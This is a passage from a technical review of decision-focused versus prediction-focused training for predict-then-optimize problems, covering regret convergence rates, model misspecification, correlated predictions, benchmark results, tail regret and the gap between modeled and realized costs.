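The decision is a number between −1 and 1, and its average cost per unit is $x$, which is drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$. The best decision is 1 when $x$ is negative and −1 when $x$ is positive. Each recorded cost is $x$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts $x - \theta$, so the only parameter to learn is the shift $\theta$, whose true value is 0. A shift of $\theta$ causes an average regret of $\theta^2/2$.

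Least squares estimates $\theta$ from the average difference between $x$ and the recorded costs. The estimate uses all $n$ observations, so its variance is $1/n$ and the average regret is $1/(2n)$.

Training on regret picks the threshold with the lowest total cost on past data. Only the observations between 0 and $\theta$ help compare those two thresholds, because both lead to the same decision everywhere else. These observations make up a fraction $\theta/2$ of the data. The noise in the comparison is about $\sqrt{2\theta/n}$, while the true difference is $\theta^2/2$. The two are equal when $\theta$ is about $2n^{-1/3}$, so training can't reliably rule out smaller values of $\theta$, and regret shrinks only at the rate $n^{-2/3}$.

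Hu and colleagues checked this by simulating 500 datasets at each of several sizes from 32 to 2,048 observations. On logarithmic axes, the slope of regret against sample size was −1.02 for least squares and −0.669 for training on regret, close to the theoretical −1 and −2/3. At the theoretical rates, cutting regret to a tenth takes 10 times as much data with least squares and about 32 times as much with training on regret.

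The general result depends on how common near-ties are, as measured by the exponent $\alpha$ in the earlier margin condition. A larger $\alpha$ means near-ties are rarer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bounds on average regret are as follows.

| Near-ties | Training on regret | Plugging in accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction ($\alpha = 0$) | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| True leads spread smoothly around zero ($\alpha = 1$) | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-1}$ |
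| Rarer near-ties ($\alpha = 2$) | $n^{-3/4}$ | $n^{-3/2}$ |
| General $\alpha$ | $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$ | $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$ |

The last column combines the earlier result that regret shrinks like the prediction error to the power $1 + \alpha$ with the fact that the error of a well-specified model with a fixed number of parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. This derivation requires the error to be small for almost every value of the features, not just on average. Hu and colleagues show that linear models and decision trees generally meet this condition.

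They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate than the slower one if it relies only on the assumption that the best decision rule is among the candidates. Least squares relies on a stronger assumption, that the true average costs are among the candidate predictions. When this holds, the sizes of costs observed far from the right threshold still help locate it. When it fails, as with the line fitted to $x^2$, those distant observations pull the fit in the wrong direction.

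#### A test on a grid of roads

Exact training on regret is too slow for realistic problems, so for a larger test Hu and colleagues used SPO+ instead, which their theorems don't directly cover. The task was to find the shortest path through a 5-by-5 grid with 40 roads, whose average costs were degree-5 polynomials in five features. They trained three kinds of model on 50 to 1,000 observations and repeated each experiment 50 times.

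Least squares gave lower regret than SPO+ when the linear model included all the necessary polynomial terms. SPO+ gave lower regret when the linear model used only the five raw features, though its regret could still be high. With a kernel method, which can approximate almost any smooth function, least squares did only slightly worse than with the correct polynomial, and its regret approached zero as the data grew. SPO+ had higher regret than least squares with the kernel method, although computing limits forced the team to train SPO+ less exactly above 500 observations.

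If a model is too simple, a more flexible one may help more than a different loss, but it needs more data. For average costs that are $\beta$ times differentiable in $p$ features, Hu and colleagues construct a predictor whose regret shrinks like $n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+p)}$. With two derivatives, five features and $\alpha = 1$, that is about $n^{-0.44}$, much slower than the $n^{-1}$ rate for a correct model with few parameters.

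Hu and colleagues also ask why anyone with a misspecified model would train a predictor on regret instead of learning a rule that maps features directly to decisions. They answer that the predictions go through an optimizer, which ensures that every decision satisfies the constraints.

### Nonlinear costs

The stock-ordering problem gives a similar result for a different reason. Suppose a missing unit still costs 9 and a leftover unit costs 1, and demand is normally distributed with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation of 20. The best order is again the 90th percentile of demand, which is the mean plus 25.6 units.

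Prediction-focused training estimates the mean from the average of past demand, and the optimizer adds 25.6 to get the order. Decision-focused training picks the mean whose resulting order would have cost least on past data. Because every order corresponds to some mean, this amounts to ordering the 90th percentile of past demand. That percentile depends mostly on the few observations near it, so it is noisier than the average. With $n$ observations, its variance is about $1{,}169/n$, compared with $400/n$ for the average. Average regret is proportional to these variances and is about $51/n$ for decision-focused training and $18/n$ for prediction-focused training.

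*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for smooth nonlinear problems. It compares three methods. Prediction-focused training fits a family of probability distributions by maximum likelihood. Decision-focused training picks the distribution from that family whose optimal decision has the lowest average cost on past data. Sample average approximation picks the decision with the lowest average cost on past data directly, without modeling the distribution.

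If the model family is well-specified, regret shrinks like $1/n$ for prediction-focused training, decision-focused training and sample average approximation, whereas in linear problems the rates differ. The comparison therefore uses the large-sample distribution of $n$ times the regret. Prediction-focused training ranks first, decision-focused training second and sample average approximation last. The ranking is by first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that for every threshold, a higher-ranked method's scaled regret is at most as likely to exceed it as a lower-ranked method's. A decision maker who cares mainly about avoiding large losses would therefore rank the methods in the same order as one who cares about the average.

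The proof starts from the fact that a smooth cost is nearly quadratic around its minimum, so regret is approximately a weighted square of the error in the estimated parameters. By the Cramér–Rao bound, maximum likelihood estimates a well-specified model's parameters with the smallest possible variance in large samples. Decision-focused training in turn beats sample average approximation because it considers only decisions that are optimal for some distribution in the family. In the one-product example, every order is optimal for some mean, so these last two methods coincide.

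When the model family is misspecified, the order reverses. Sample average approximation doesn't depend on the family, so its regret approaches zero as the data grow. The other two methods generally keep some regret, and decision-focused training never keeps more than prediction-focused training. The same ranking of these two holds when the decision depends on features. Sample average approximation is excluded from that comparison because, without a model, it could assign any decision to feature values that don't appear in the data.

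Elmachtoub and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations where each missing unit cost 5 and each leftover unit cost 1. In one simulation, demand for five products had means of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model learned a single parameter that determined all five means. The misspecified version assumed standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The orderings matched the theory with samples of only 10 to 50 observations. They also matched when the company had limited capacity, when demand depended on two features, and in a portfolio problem with two assets.

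These are small problems in which the correct model has few parameters. The theorem assumes that the best decision determines the model's parameters. This assumption fails when the model is heavily overparameterized. Elmachtoub and colleagues also warn that estimates for a correct model with many parameters can be so noisy that a simpler, misspecified model leads to better decisions.

### How much misspecification does it take?

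Under the 2023 theorems, even slight misspecification reverses the ranking in favor of decision-focused training, but only in the limit of unlimited data. With a finite sample, prediction-focused training can still win if the harm from misspecification is smaller than the benefit of less noisy estimates. The result for well-specified models can therefore still be useful, even though every practical model is slightly wrong.

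Suppose the company assumes a standard deviation of 18 when the true value is 20. With prediction-focused training, it now orders 23.1 units more than the estimated mean instead of 25.6, so it keeps ordering too little. Decision-focused training compensates by overestimating the mean by about 2.6 units, so the order doesn't change. The table gives approximate average regret. Even the best order costs 35 on average.

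| Observations | Prediction-focused, assumed deviation 20 | Prediction-focused, assumed deviation 18 | Decision-focused, either assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

With the wrong assumption, the two methods perform about equally well at 100 observations. If the mistake were smaller, decision-focused training would need more data to catch up. For example, if the company assumed 19.5, prediction-focused training would perform better until about 1,800 observations.

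*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) works out this dependence for smooth nonlinear problems in general. Its main measure of misspecification, $\delta$, is how much more the decisions cost under prediction-focused training than under decision-focused training when data are unlimited. With an assumed deviation of 18, $\delta$ is 0.30. Another measure, $B_0$, bounds how much certain variances and curvatures differ between the true distribution and the fitted model.

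Regret can be split into a constant, a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and a term that shrinks like $1/n$. Decision-focused training is at least as good on the constant and the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term, whatever the model, which has been called its "double benefit".

The constant is the regret that remains with unlimited data. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ term comes from the slope of the true cost at the parameters that training approaches. Decision-focused training approaches the parameters that minimize this cost, where the slope is zero, so small estimation errors hardly matter. Prediction-focused training may approach parameters where the slope is not zero. In the example with an assumed deviation of 18, underestimating the mean by one unit raises the expected cost by about 0.24, and overestimating it by one unit lowers the cost by about the same amount. With 100 observations, the estimated mean is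 typically off by 2 units, so regret varies by about 0.5 between datasets. These errors cancel on average but make the outcome less predictable.

Prediction-focused training has the advantage in the $1/n$ term when the model is well-specified. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that it keeps this advantage when the model is slightly misspecified, if $B_0$ is small enough.

Their main theorems combine these terms to compare how likely each method is to exceed a given regret. In the example, decision-focused training has no regret in the limit and prediction-focused training has 0.30. For any threshold between these values, enough data makes prediction-focused training almost certain to exceed it and decision-focused training almost certain to stay below it. This holds however small $\delta$ is, although a smaller $\delta$ requires more data. For thresholds far above both limits, prediction-focused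 training can be safer if the misspecification is slight, because its less noisy estimates make very large regrets rarer. Between these two ranges of thresholds, neither method is better in general. These comparisons include error terms that disappear only as the data grow, so they don't give a reliable crossover point for a small dataset.

In a simulation in the 2023 paper, Elmachtoub and colleagues used the same five products and moved the assumed standard deviations step by step from the correct values toward the wrong ones. Prediction-focused training had the lowest regret when the model was close to correct. As the assumptions got worse, the ranking gradually reversed, and the regret of both model-based methods stopped falling with more data.

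### When several predictions combine into one cost

In the cases so far, decision-focused learning helps because the model is wrong. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing*, by Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, shows that it can also help when the cost multiplies two predicted quantities, even with unlimited data and the best possible predictions.

Suppose a company is choosing between two depots to minimize total delivery time, which is the number of parcels times the minutes per parcel. Half of all days are dry, with 10 parcels, and half are rainy, with 30. A parcel from the city center depot takes 10 minutes on dry days and 30 on rainy days, while one from the depot by the motorway always takes 22 minutes.

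One model correctly predicts an average of 20 parcels, and another correctly predicts an average of 20 minutes per parcel from the center. Multiplying them gives 400 minutes a day, against 440 for the motorway depot, so the optimizer picks the center. But the true average for the center is $(10 \cdot 10 + 30 \cdot 30)/2 = 500$ minutes. Rain raises demand and travel time together, and the average of a product is

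$$\mathbb{E}[ab] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \text{Cov}(a, b).$$

The covariance here is 100 minutes, more than the center's apparent 40-minute advantage. Decision-focused training can correct for this by predicting 25 minutes per parcel for the center, which overestimates the average travel time but gives the correct total of 500 minutes.

Cameron and colleagues prove that the loss from ignoring such correlations has no upper limit. Their construction uses pairs of quantities that are each positive on average but never both nonzero at once. For example, suppose half the time $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 0, and the rest of the time $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 2. Their product is always 0, but predicting each separately gives 1 and 1, so the optimizer calculates a cost of 1. It will therefore choose an alternative with a cost of 0.5, if there is one. With 100 such choices and an unavoidable cost of 1,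 the total cost is 51 when it could have been 1, and the ratio grows with the number of choices.

Cameron and colleagues show that separate accurate predictions are optimal in this class of problems under either of two conditions. The first is that the cost is a linear combination of the predicted quantities, such as driving time plus loading time, even if those quantities are correlated. The second is that the cost is a product of two quantities that are independent once the features are known. For every nonlinear combination, however, they can construct a problem in which separate predictions lead to a worse decision.

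They then simulated placing a single facility, with 20 possible sites and 20 customers. Travel times to half of the sites were correlated with demand. At a correlation of zero, separate predictions did as well as decision-focused training. As the correlation rose toward 1, separate predictions increasingly underestimated the cost of the affected sites and often led to the wrong choice. Negative correlations also made the estimates wrong, but did little harm because the best site usually still ranked first. Decision-focused training matched the best achievable result at every correlation.

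That best achievable result came from a very simple method, averaging past values of demand times travel time for each customer and site. This method also trains for accuracy, but its target is the product. The simulation is therefore strong evidence against predicting the two factors separately, but weak evidence for decision-focused training. A company that has recorded both factors together can predict their product with any standard method, which makes the problem linear again.

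Cameron and colleagues found published applications in bus planning, ride sharing, car manufacturing and freight that multiply a prediction of demand by a separate prediction of travel time or cost. Weather or the season could plausibly affect both. The raw data for these applications had not been published, so nobody knows how much such correlations worsen decisions in practice.

### What a practitioner can check

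The first step is to check whether the formula for the optimizer's cost contains a product of two predictions. If it does, the average product of the two models' errors on held-out cases estimates the missing covariance, as long as both models are right on average given the features. If the covariance is large enough to change the ranking of the options, the possible remedies are to predict the product directly, add the shared cause as a feature, or use decision-focused training. If the cost is nonlinear in some other way, as in the stock-ordering problem, the model should predict a distribution or the relevant percentile before anyone compares training methods.

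One way to look for harmful misspecification in a linear problem is to compare the actual costs of the two best options in held-out cases where the model predicts a near-tie between them. With a good model, neither option should have a systematically lower cost. In the $x^2$ example, the least-squares line predicts a tie at $x = 5/6$, where the first route is actually 18 minutes faster. An overall measure of fit could easily miss this error because it averages over all cases. If the model predicts hardly any near-ties, and the options it predicts to be much better are in fact better on held-out data, neither training method can improve decisions much.

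When the near-ties show a bias, a more flexible predictor is worth trying before a new loss, because the kernel model did well in the grid test. The case for decision-focused training is stronger if the company needs a simple model or doesn't have enough data for a flexible one.

It also helps to train both methods on a quarter, half and all of the training data and compare the average cost of their decisions on the same held-out cases, which doesn't require knowing the best possible decisions. If decisions from prediction-focused training stop improving with more data while those from decision-focused training keep improving, the model is probably misspecified. If prediction-focused training is ahead and both are still improving, more data will probably help more than a new loss function. The comparison needs many held-out cases because the differences can be small. In the example with an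 assumed deviation of 18, the lasting extra cost is less than 1% of the total.

These checks, like most of the theory, assume that the records contain the outcome of every option. A courier that times only the routes its vans actually take can't calculate how long another route would have taken. Hu and colleagues list this case as an open question.

When the two methods' held-out costs are too close to tell apart, Hu and colleagues give practical reasons to prefer training for accuracy. It works with any regression method, staff can check a forecast against their own experience in minutes, and the forecast remains useful if a road closes or the company changes its constraints.

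## How large are the gains in experiments and in use?

In published experiments, the effects of decision-focused training range from cutting regret by more than 70% to making decisions much worse. The gains tend to be large where the theory predicts them, for instance when the model is too simple for the data, but they depend heavily on the decision-focused method used. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and historical records.

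### The first experiments

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on shortest paths through a 5-by-5 grid with 40 roads, a test that many later papers reuse. Each simulated morning has five random features, and about half of them affect any given road. To get a road's travel time, the simulation adds up the features that affect it, divides by $\sqrt{5}$, adds 3, raises the result to a power called the degree, and adds 1. The noisy version then multiplies this by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5.

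The degree controls how badly a linear model fits. The table gives the travel time before noise for three scores. A typical road's score lies between the lowest and highest of these on about two thirds of mornings.

| Degree | Score of 2.3 | Score of 3 | Score of 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 10 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 29 | 82 | 188 |
| 8 | 784 | 6,562 | 35,126 |

A straight line fits the first two rows well. At degree 8, a few mornings with high scores have such long travel times that they dominate the squared error, so least squares fits those mornings better and the rest worse.

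Elmachtoub and Grigas compared SPO+ with three methods trained for accuracy. Two used the same linear model as SPO+, one fitted by least squares and the other by minimizing absolute errors, which is less sensitive to extreme values. The third was a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees. They trained on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 mornings, repeated each experiment 50 times and measured regret on 10,000 new mornings.

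At degrees 1 and 2, the three linear models did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the data were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally had the lowest regret. The random forest almost always did worst with 100 mornings but did about as well as SPO+ with 5,000, so with enough data, a flexible model trained for accuracy could be used instead of training with the new loss.

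A test with portfolios of 50 simulated assets showed a similar pattern, although SPO+ needed higher degrees to gain an advantage. In both tests, Elmachtoub and Grigas reported regret but not modeled performance, so their results don't show how large the disappointment was.

Some researchers express regret as total regret divided by the total cost of the best decisions. Others calculate a percentage for each case and then average the percentages. Suppose a van's best route takes 10 minutes one morning and 100 minutes another, and the chosen route takes 2 minutes longer each time. Regret is 3.6% by the first calculation and 11% by the second, so percentages from different papers are often not comparable.

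### Ten methods on seven problems

In their survey, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues benchmarked ten decision-focused methods against a baseline of prediction-focused training. They tuned every method, including the baseline, for the lowest regret on validation data, then trained each from ten random starting points. The table covers six of the benchmark's seven problems. It omits the seventh, which has no baseline because its data contain the best decisions but not the costs.

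| Problem | Predictor | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path through a grid | Linear | Baseline best at degree 1 and level with SPO+ at degree 2; nine of ten methods better at degree 8 |
| Portfolio of simulated assets | Linear | SPO+ slightly better except at degree 1; four methods worse |
| Shortest path across video-game maps | Convolutional neural network | All eight methods tested better by a wide margin |
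| Scheduling jobs around electricity prices | Linear | SPO+ among the best; four methods worse |
| Knapsack based on electricity prices | Linear | SPO+ and four others better at every capacity; ranking losses poor, especially at high capacities |
| Matching research articles | Small neural network | Regret above 80% for every method; most methods clearly better only under the strictest constraints |

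The ranking of the methods varied by problem. The perturbed Fenchel-Young loss had the lowest regret on the grid at degree 8 but did worse than the baseline on portfolios. Wilder and colleagues' quadratic smoothing was among the best methods for matching and for one of the knapsacks, but did poorly on scheduling. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues suggest this is because the smoothed problem allows fractions of jobs, and the best fractional schedule may look very different from the best schedule of whole jobs. SPO+ was often not the best method, but it did well on most problems.

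On the game maps, training for accuracy did far worse than every decision-focused method, and its regret grew with the size of the map. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the theory, because the costs depend on terrain visible in the image and the neural network is flexible, so training for accuracy should do well. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues point out that a larger map has more places where an error of a given size can change the route. This explains why regret grows, but not why training for accuracy left such harmful errors.

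The predictor was linear in four of the six problems. For the grid problem, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues chose a linear model to test the methods with imperfect predictions. The benchmark therefore shows which loss works best for a given model, but not whether a company would gain more from a new loss or from a better model.

Tuning was also uneven. The baseline had eight possible settings, all learning rates, while one perturbation method had 576 combinations. But SPO+ had the same eight settings as the baseline, so extra tuning can't explain its advantage.

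### A benchmark with a more flexible predictor

*Rethinking and Benchmarking Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Geng, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) tested up to ten decision-focused methods on each of seven problems, using a small neural network as the predictor. The table shows regret for the baseline and three of these methods. Listwise ranking converts the costs of the decisions in a pool into probabilities, giving better decisions higher probabilities, and penalizes differences between the predicted and true probabilities. The learned loss is the method of Shah and colleagues. The last column shows how many of the decision-focused methods had lower regret than the baseline.

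| Problem | Baseline | SPO+ | Listwise ranking | Learned loss | Methods better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, simulated | 6.6% | 6.2% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 4 of 10 |
| Knapsack, electricity prices | 8.7% | 8.3% | 8.0% | 8.6% | 4 of 10 |
| Scheduling | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 5 of 9 |
| Advertising budget | 20.3% | 5.6% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 5 of 9 |
| Picking the highest values | 0.1% | 160.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 of 9 |
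| Matching | 93.0% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 9 of 10 |
| Portfolio (not a percentage) | 0.243 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.160 | 2 of 10 |

Decision-focused training had lower regret than the baseline in 29 of the 67 comparisons. On the knapsack and scheduling problems, even the best methods gained less than one percentage point. The results table gives no margins of error, so differences this small may be due to chance.

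The gain was much larger for the advertising budget problem, where the optimizer chooses websites that together reach as many people as possible at least once. It multiplies predicted probabilities to calculate how many people a set of websites will miss. As explained in the previous section, predictions that are individually accurate can lead to bad decisions when the objective multiplies them, which may account for part of the gain.

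The baseline was almost perfect at the simple task of picking the highest values. SPO+ had a regret above 100%, which means the items it picked had a negative total value. Another method had the same regret to three decimals, which suggests that both models learned the same wrong ranking.

Decision-focused training can be unstable and can overfit. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, attribute the instability to a loss that is flat in some places and changes sharply in others. They combine the gradient of the decision loss with that of the prediction loss, and reduce the influence of the prediction loss as training proceeds. According to *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation* (2025), a decision loss also increases the risk of overfitting when the data are noisy.

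The best method differs from row to row in Geng and colleagues' results. Picking the lowest regret in each row after seeing the test results overstates the gain, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. To avoid this, a company would have to pick its method using validation data and then measure regret on new cases.

Geng and colleagues also trained models for a simulated knapsack with a capacity of 30 and then used them with capacities of 60, 90 and 120. Most of the decision-focused models did worse at the larger capacities.

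On the training data for the electricity knapsack, models trained with SPO+, listwise ranking or the learned loss had lower regret but larger prediction errors than models trained on squared error. Geng and colleagues don't report the modeled value of the chosen items, and Mandi, Kotary and colleagues don't report modeled performance in their benchmark.

### What average regret hides

A low average regret can hide a few very bad decisions. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, therefore measure tail regret, the average regret over the worst 10% of cases (a form of conditional value at risk).

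A modified version of the grid separates tail regret from average regret by making some roads usually very fast but occasionally very slow. The simulation multiplies these roads' travel times by about 0.1 with 80% probability, and by about 3 otherwise. If the van can take either one of these risky roads or an ordinary one, both with a base time of 10 minutes, the risky road takes about 1 minute on most mornings and about 30 minutes on the others.

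| Road | Average time | Average regret | Tail regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6.8 minutes | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Ordinary | 10 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 9 minutes |

Always taking the ordinary road more than halves tail regret, but it makes the average trip 3.2 minutes longer.

Mandi and colleagues adapt SPO+ by giving more weight to training examples with a high loss. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\eta$ is the 90th percentile of the losses in the current batch, the weight is

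$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell_i/\eta - 1)}}.$$

With $\beta = 10$, an example whose loss is half the threshold gets a weight below 0.01. At the threshold the weight is 0.5, and at twice the threshold it is almost 1. With $\beta$ close to zero, all examples get nearly the same weight, as in ordinary SPO+. The optimizer doesn't change, so decisions take no longer to compute.

The table shows tail regret, averaged over five runs with 1,000 test cases each. Like the risky roads, the risky knapsack items and assets usually have good values but occasionally have bad ones.

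| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | Reweighted SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, standard data | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Knapsack, standard data | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Shortest path, risky roads | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
| Knapsack, risky items | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |
| Portfolio, risky assets | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

On the standard data, SPO+ reduces tail regret as much as its reweighted version. With risky roads or items, SPO+ has about twice the tail regret of training on squared error. Reweighting removes this disadvantage. The reweighted version's advantage over squared error is clearer for the knapsack than for the shortest path, where the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

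Mandi and colleagues attribute the poor results of SPO+ to the equal weight it gives every example, which keeps average regret low but not tail regret. This can't be the whole explanation, because squared error also weights examples equally. The skewed travel times may be another cause. As an earlier example showed, when costs are skewed, SPO+ can favor a route that is faster on most mornings but slower on average, which would raise both average and tail regret.

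Mandi and colleagues say that SPO+ has low average regret in their tests but give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from skewed costs or how much the reweighted method raises average regret. They don't report modeled performance either.

In a job-scheduling experiment with real electricity prices, SPO+ reduced tail regret by about 4% compared with squared error, and the reweighted version reduced it by between 5% and 6%. When rare extreme prices were added to the data, the reductions were about 1% for SPO+ and up to 6% for the reweighted version.

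Low tail regret doesn't necessarily protect against very long trips. In an example from the same paper, one route always takes 30 minutes. Another takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a tunnel is open. The 30-minute route has a tail regret of 25 minutes because it misses the open tunnel. The tunnel route has a tail regret of 10 minutes, although it is slower on most days and on average. An ambulance service that wants to avoid long trips should therefore limit the tail of the travel time itself.

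### Evidence from real applications

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues review applications that use real data, and the results are mixed. In a 2022 study of electricity storage, Sang and colleagues found lower regret when they trained price forecasts with the SPO approach. In a 2021 study of delivery routes, Mandi and others found no advantage over prediction-focused training, which they attributed to having fewer than 200 examples.

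Geng and colleagues tested advertising decisions with data from a lending platform. The platform can contact each user through a combination of channels, such as app notifications, text messages and phone calls. The model predicts how likely each user is to respond to each combination, and the optimizer allocates a fixed budget.

The records include users' responses only to the advertising they actually received, so regret can't be calculated. Geng and colleagues point out that a live test would cost more and carry more risk, so they used past data to estimate what they call uplift. They compared users who happened to receive the combination the optimizer picked with users who received something else. Uplift was 0.069 for the baseline, and 0.088, 0.134 and 0.135 for three decision-focused methods.

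This comparison can't separate the effect of the advertising from differences between the users. If the platform had mostly phoned people already likely to take out a loan, a model that recommended phoning the same people would have a high uplift even if the calls had no effect. The two methods with the highest uplift were also among the three worst on both knapsack problems, so it is hard to say whether they suit advertising better or score well only because of how uplift is measured.

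Missing outcomes also complicate training. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a review of the five-year SAHELI project on maternal and child health in India, describes one way to train without the missing outcomes. The project aims to get more mothers to listen to health information by phone. A model predicts the probability that a mother will start or stop listening, with and without an intervention to encourage her. The system uses these probabilities to calculate a Whittle index for each mother, which measures how valuable it is to intervene now. It then decides whom to help based on the index.

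Prediction-focused training makes the probabilities as accurate as possible. The decision-focused version instead maximizes an estimate of how well the resulting policy would have done, based on records collected under a different policy. If $P$ contains the predicted probabilities, $W$ the Whittle indices, $\pi$ the resulting policy and $\hat{V}$ its estimated value, the gradient for the model's parameters $\theta$ is

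$$\frac{d\hat{V}}{d\theta} = \frac{d\hat{V}}{d\pi} \cdot \frac{d\pi}{dW} \cdot \frac{dW}{dP} \cdot \frac{dP}{d\theta}.$$

Training a policy to maximize its value as estimated from old records doesn't require knowing the best possible decisions, but it brings back the optimizer's curse. Training favors policies that happen to look better on those records than they are, so a high estimate on the same records is weak evidence of a real gain.

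A field trial can measure the gain directly by randomly assigning mothers to a decision-focused system, a prediction-focused system or a control group. Researchers have to compare the decision-focused group with the prediction-focused group, not just with the control group. The difference between the two systems may be due to chance even if only the decision-focused group does significantly better than the control group.

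## Does decision-focused training close the gap between modeled and realized performance?

Decision-focused training doesn't close the gap by itself. It can reduce regret to zero while the modeled cost of the chosen decision stays far from its realized cost. In several experiments, it also made forecasts less realistic than ordinary training did.

A third cost is easy to confuse with the modeled and realized costs. The training cost is what the model's decisions would have cost on the past cases it learned from, whereas the realized cost comes from new cases. Averaged over many cases,

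$$\text{disappointment} = (\text{realized} - \text{training}) + (\text{training} - \text{modeled}).$$

Decision-focused training lowers the training cost, which is the cost of the chosen decisions on the training data. The difference between realized and training cost comes from overfitting, and it shrinks as the data grow. The difference between training and modeled cost depends on how accurately the forecasts predict the cost of the decisions the optimizer picks, and the regret loss doesn't measure that accuracy.

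### Zero regret with any amount of disappointment

In the earlier example of fitting a straight line to a curve, one route takes $x^2$ hours and the other always takes one hour. Data are unlimited, so the travel time measured in training equals the realized travel time. Any rising line through $(1, 1)$ gives zero regret, because the van then takes the first route exactly when $x$ is below 1.

A line with slope $a$ predicts $1 + a(x - 1)$ hours for the first route. The company knows the time of the other route, so disappointment arises only when $x$ is below 1. With $x$ uniform between 0 and 2, it averages

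$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \left(x^2 - 1 - a(x-1)\right) dx = \frac{a}{4} - \frac{1}{3} \text{ hours}.$$

| Model of the first route | Modeled cost | Realized cost | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line, $2x - 2/3$ | 39.2 min | 40.8 min | 0.8 min | 1.6 min (0.027 hours) |
| Zero-regret line, slope 4/3 | 40 min | 40 min | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-regret line, slope 2 | 30 min | 40 min | 0 | 10 min (0.17 hours) |
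| Zero-regret line, slope 10 | −90 min | 40 min | 0 | 130 min (2.17 hours) |
| Constant forecast of 80 minutes | 60 min | 60 min | 20 min | 0 |

The line with slope 10 predicts a travel time of minus nine hours when $x = 0$, yet its predictions always lead to the faster route. The line with slope 2 has the smallest squared error of all the zero-regret lines, but it still underestimates trip times by 10 minutes on average. Switching to it from the least-squares line saves 47 seconds of travel but increases the underestimate by more than eight minutes.

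Some zero-regret lines have a positive SPO+ loss, including the one with no average disappointment. SPO+ is zero only if the predicted lead of the faster route is at least half its true lead. For lines through $(1, 1)$, that requires a slope of at least 1.5, so every line with zero SPO+ loss has an average disappointment of at least 2.5 minutes. Average disappointment has no upper limit, because steeper lines also have zero loss.

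Even the line with slope 4/3 is right only on average. When $x = 0$, the trip takes 20 minutes longer than forecast, and when $x = 2/3$, it takes almost 7 minutes less. A customer who always orders on dry mornings would therefore still get inaccurate forecasts.

### Small regret and large disappointment

In some problems, zero regret guarantees zero disappointment. Suppose an investor puts an amount $w$ into an asset with expected return $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and wants to maximize $\mu w - \lambda \sigma^2 w^2$. With a forecast $\hat{\mu}$, the optimizer picks $w = \hat{\mu}/(2\lambda\sigma^2)$. Every change in the forecast changes the decision, so only the correct forecast has zero regret.

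However, training rarely reduces regret to zero. For example, if the best achievable value is 100, a forecast that is 10% too high might lead to a decision with a modeled value of 121 and a realized value of 99. Regret is then 1, while disappointment (modeled minus realized value) is 22. For small errors, regret again grows with the square of the error, but disappointment grows in proportion to it, so the modeled value can be far from the realized value even when regret looks negligible.

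### Inflated forecasts in practice

In *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, Wang and Hasuike (2026) trained linear models to predict monthly returns using SPO+, a training method that rewards only the decision. One dataset contained the Dow Jones stocks, and two others contained eight and ten exchange-traded funds. Each month from 2020 to 2026, they used nine months of data for training and three for tuning, then chose a new portfolio by weighing predicted return against risk and a 0.5% trading cost.

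The SPO+ forecasts varied far more than actual returns or the forecasts of a linear model trained for accuracy. Monthly turnover, the share of the portfolio replaced, was about 95% for the Dow stocks and between 84% and 88% for the funds. Raising the risk penalty from 0.1 to 50 hardly changed turnover.

Inflated forecasts can affect decisions here because trading costs don't grow with the forecasts. Replacing one stock with another costs 1% of the amount moved, since the investor pays for both the sale and the purchase. If the forecasts are 1.5% and 2%, the switch isn't worthwhile because the difference is only 0.5%. If both forecasts are ten times as large, the difference is 5% and the switch seems worthwhile.

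But inflation can't fully explain the turnover, because the model trained for accuracy also replaced about 93% of its Dow portfolio each month. A portfolio based on historical averages, without a trained model, replaced only 22% at the lowest risk penalty. Both trained models had less than a year of training data, so noisy forecasts may have contributed to their turnover.

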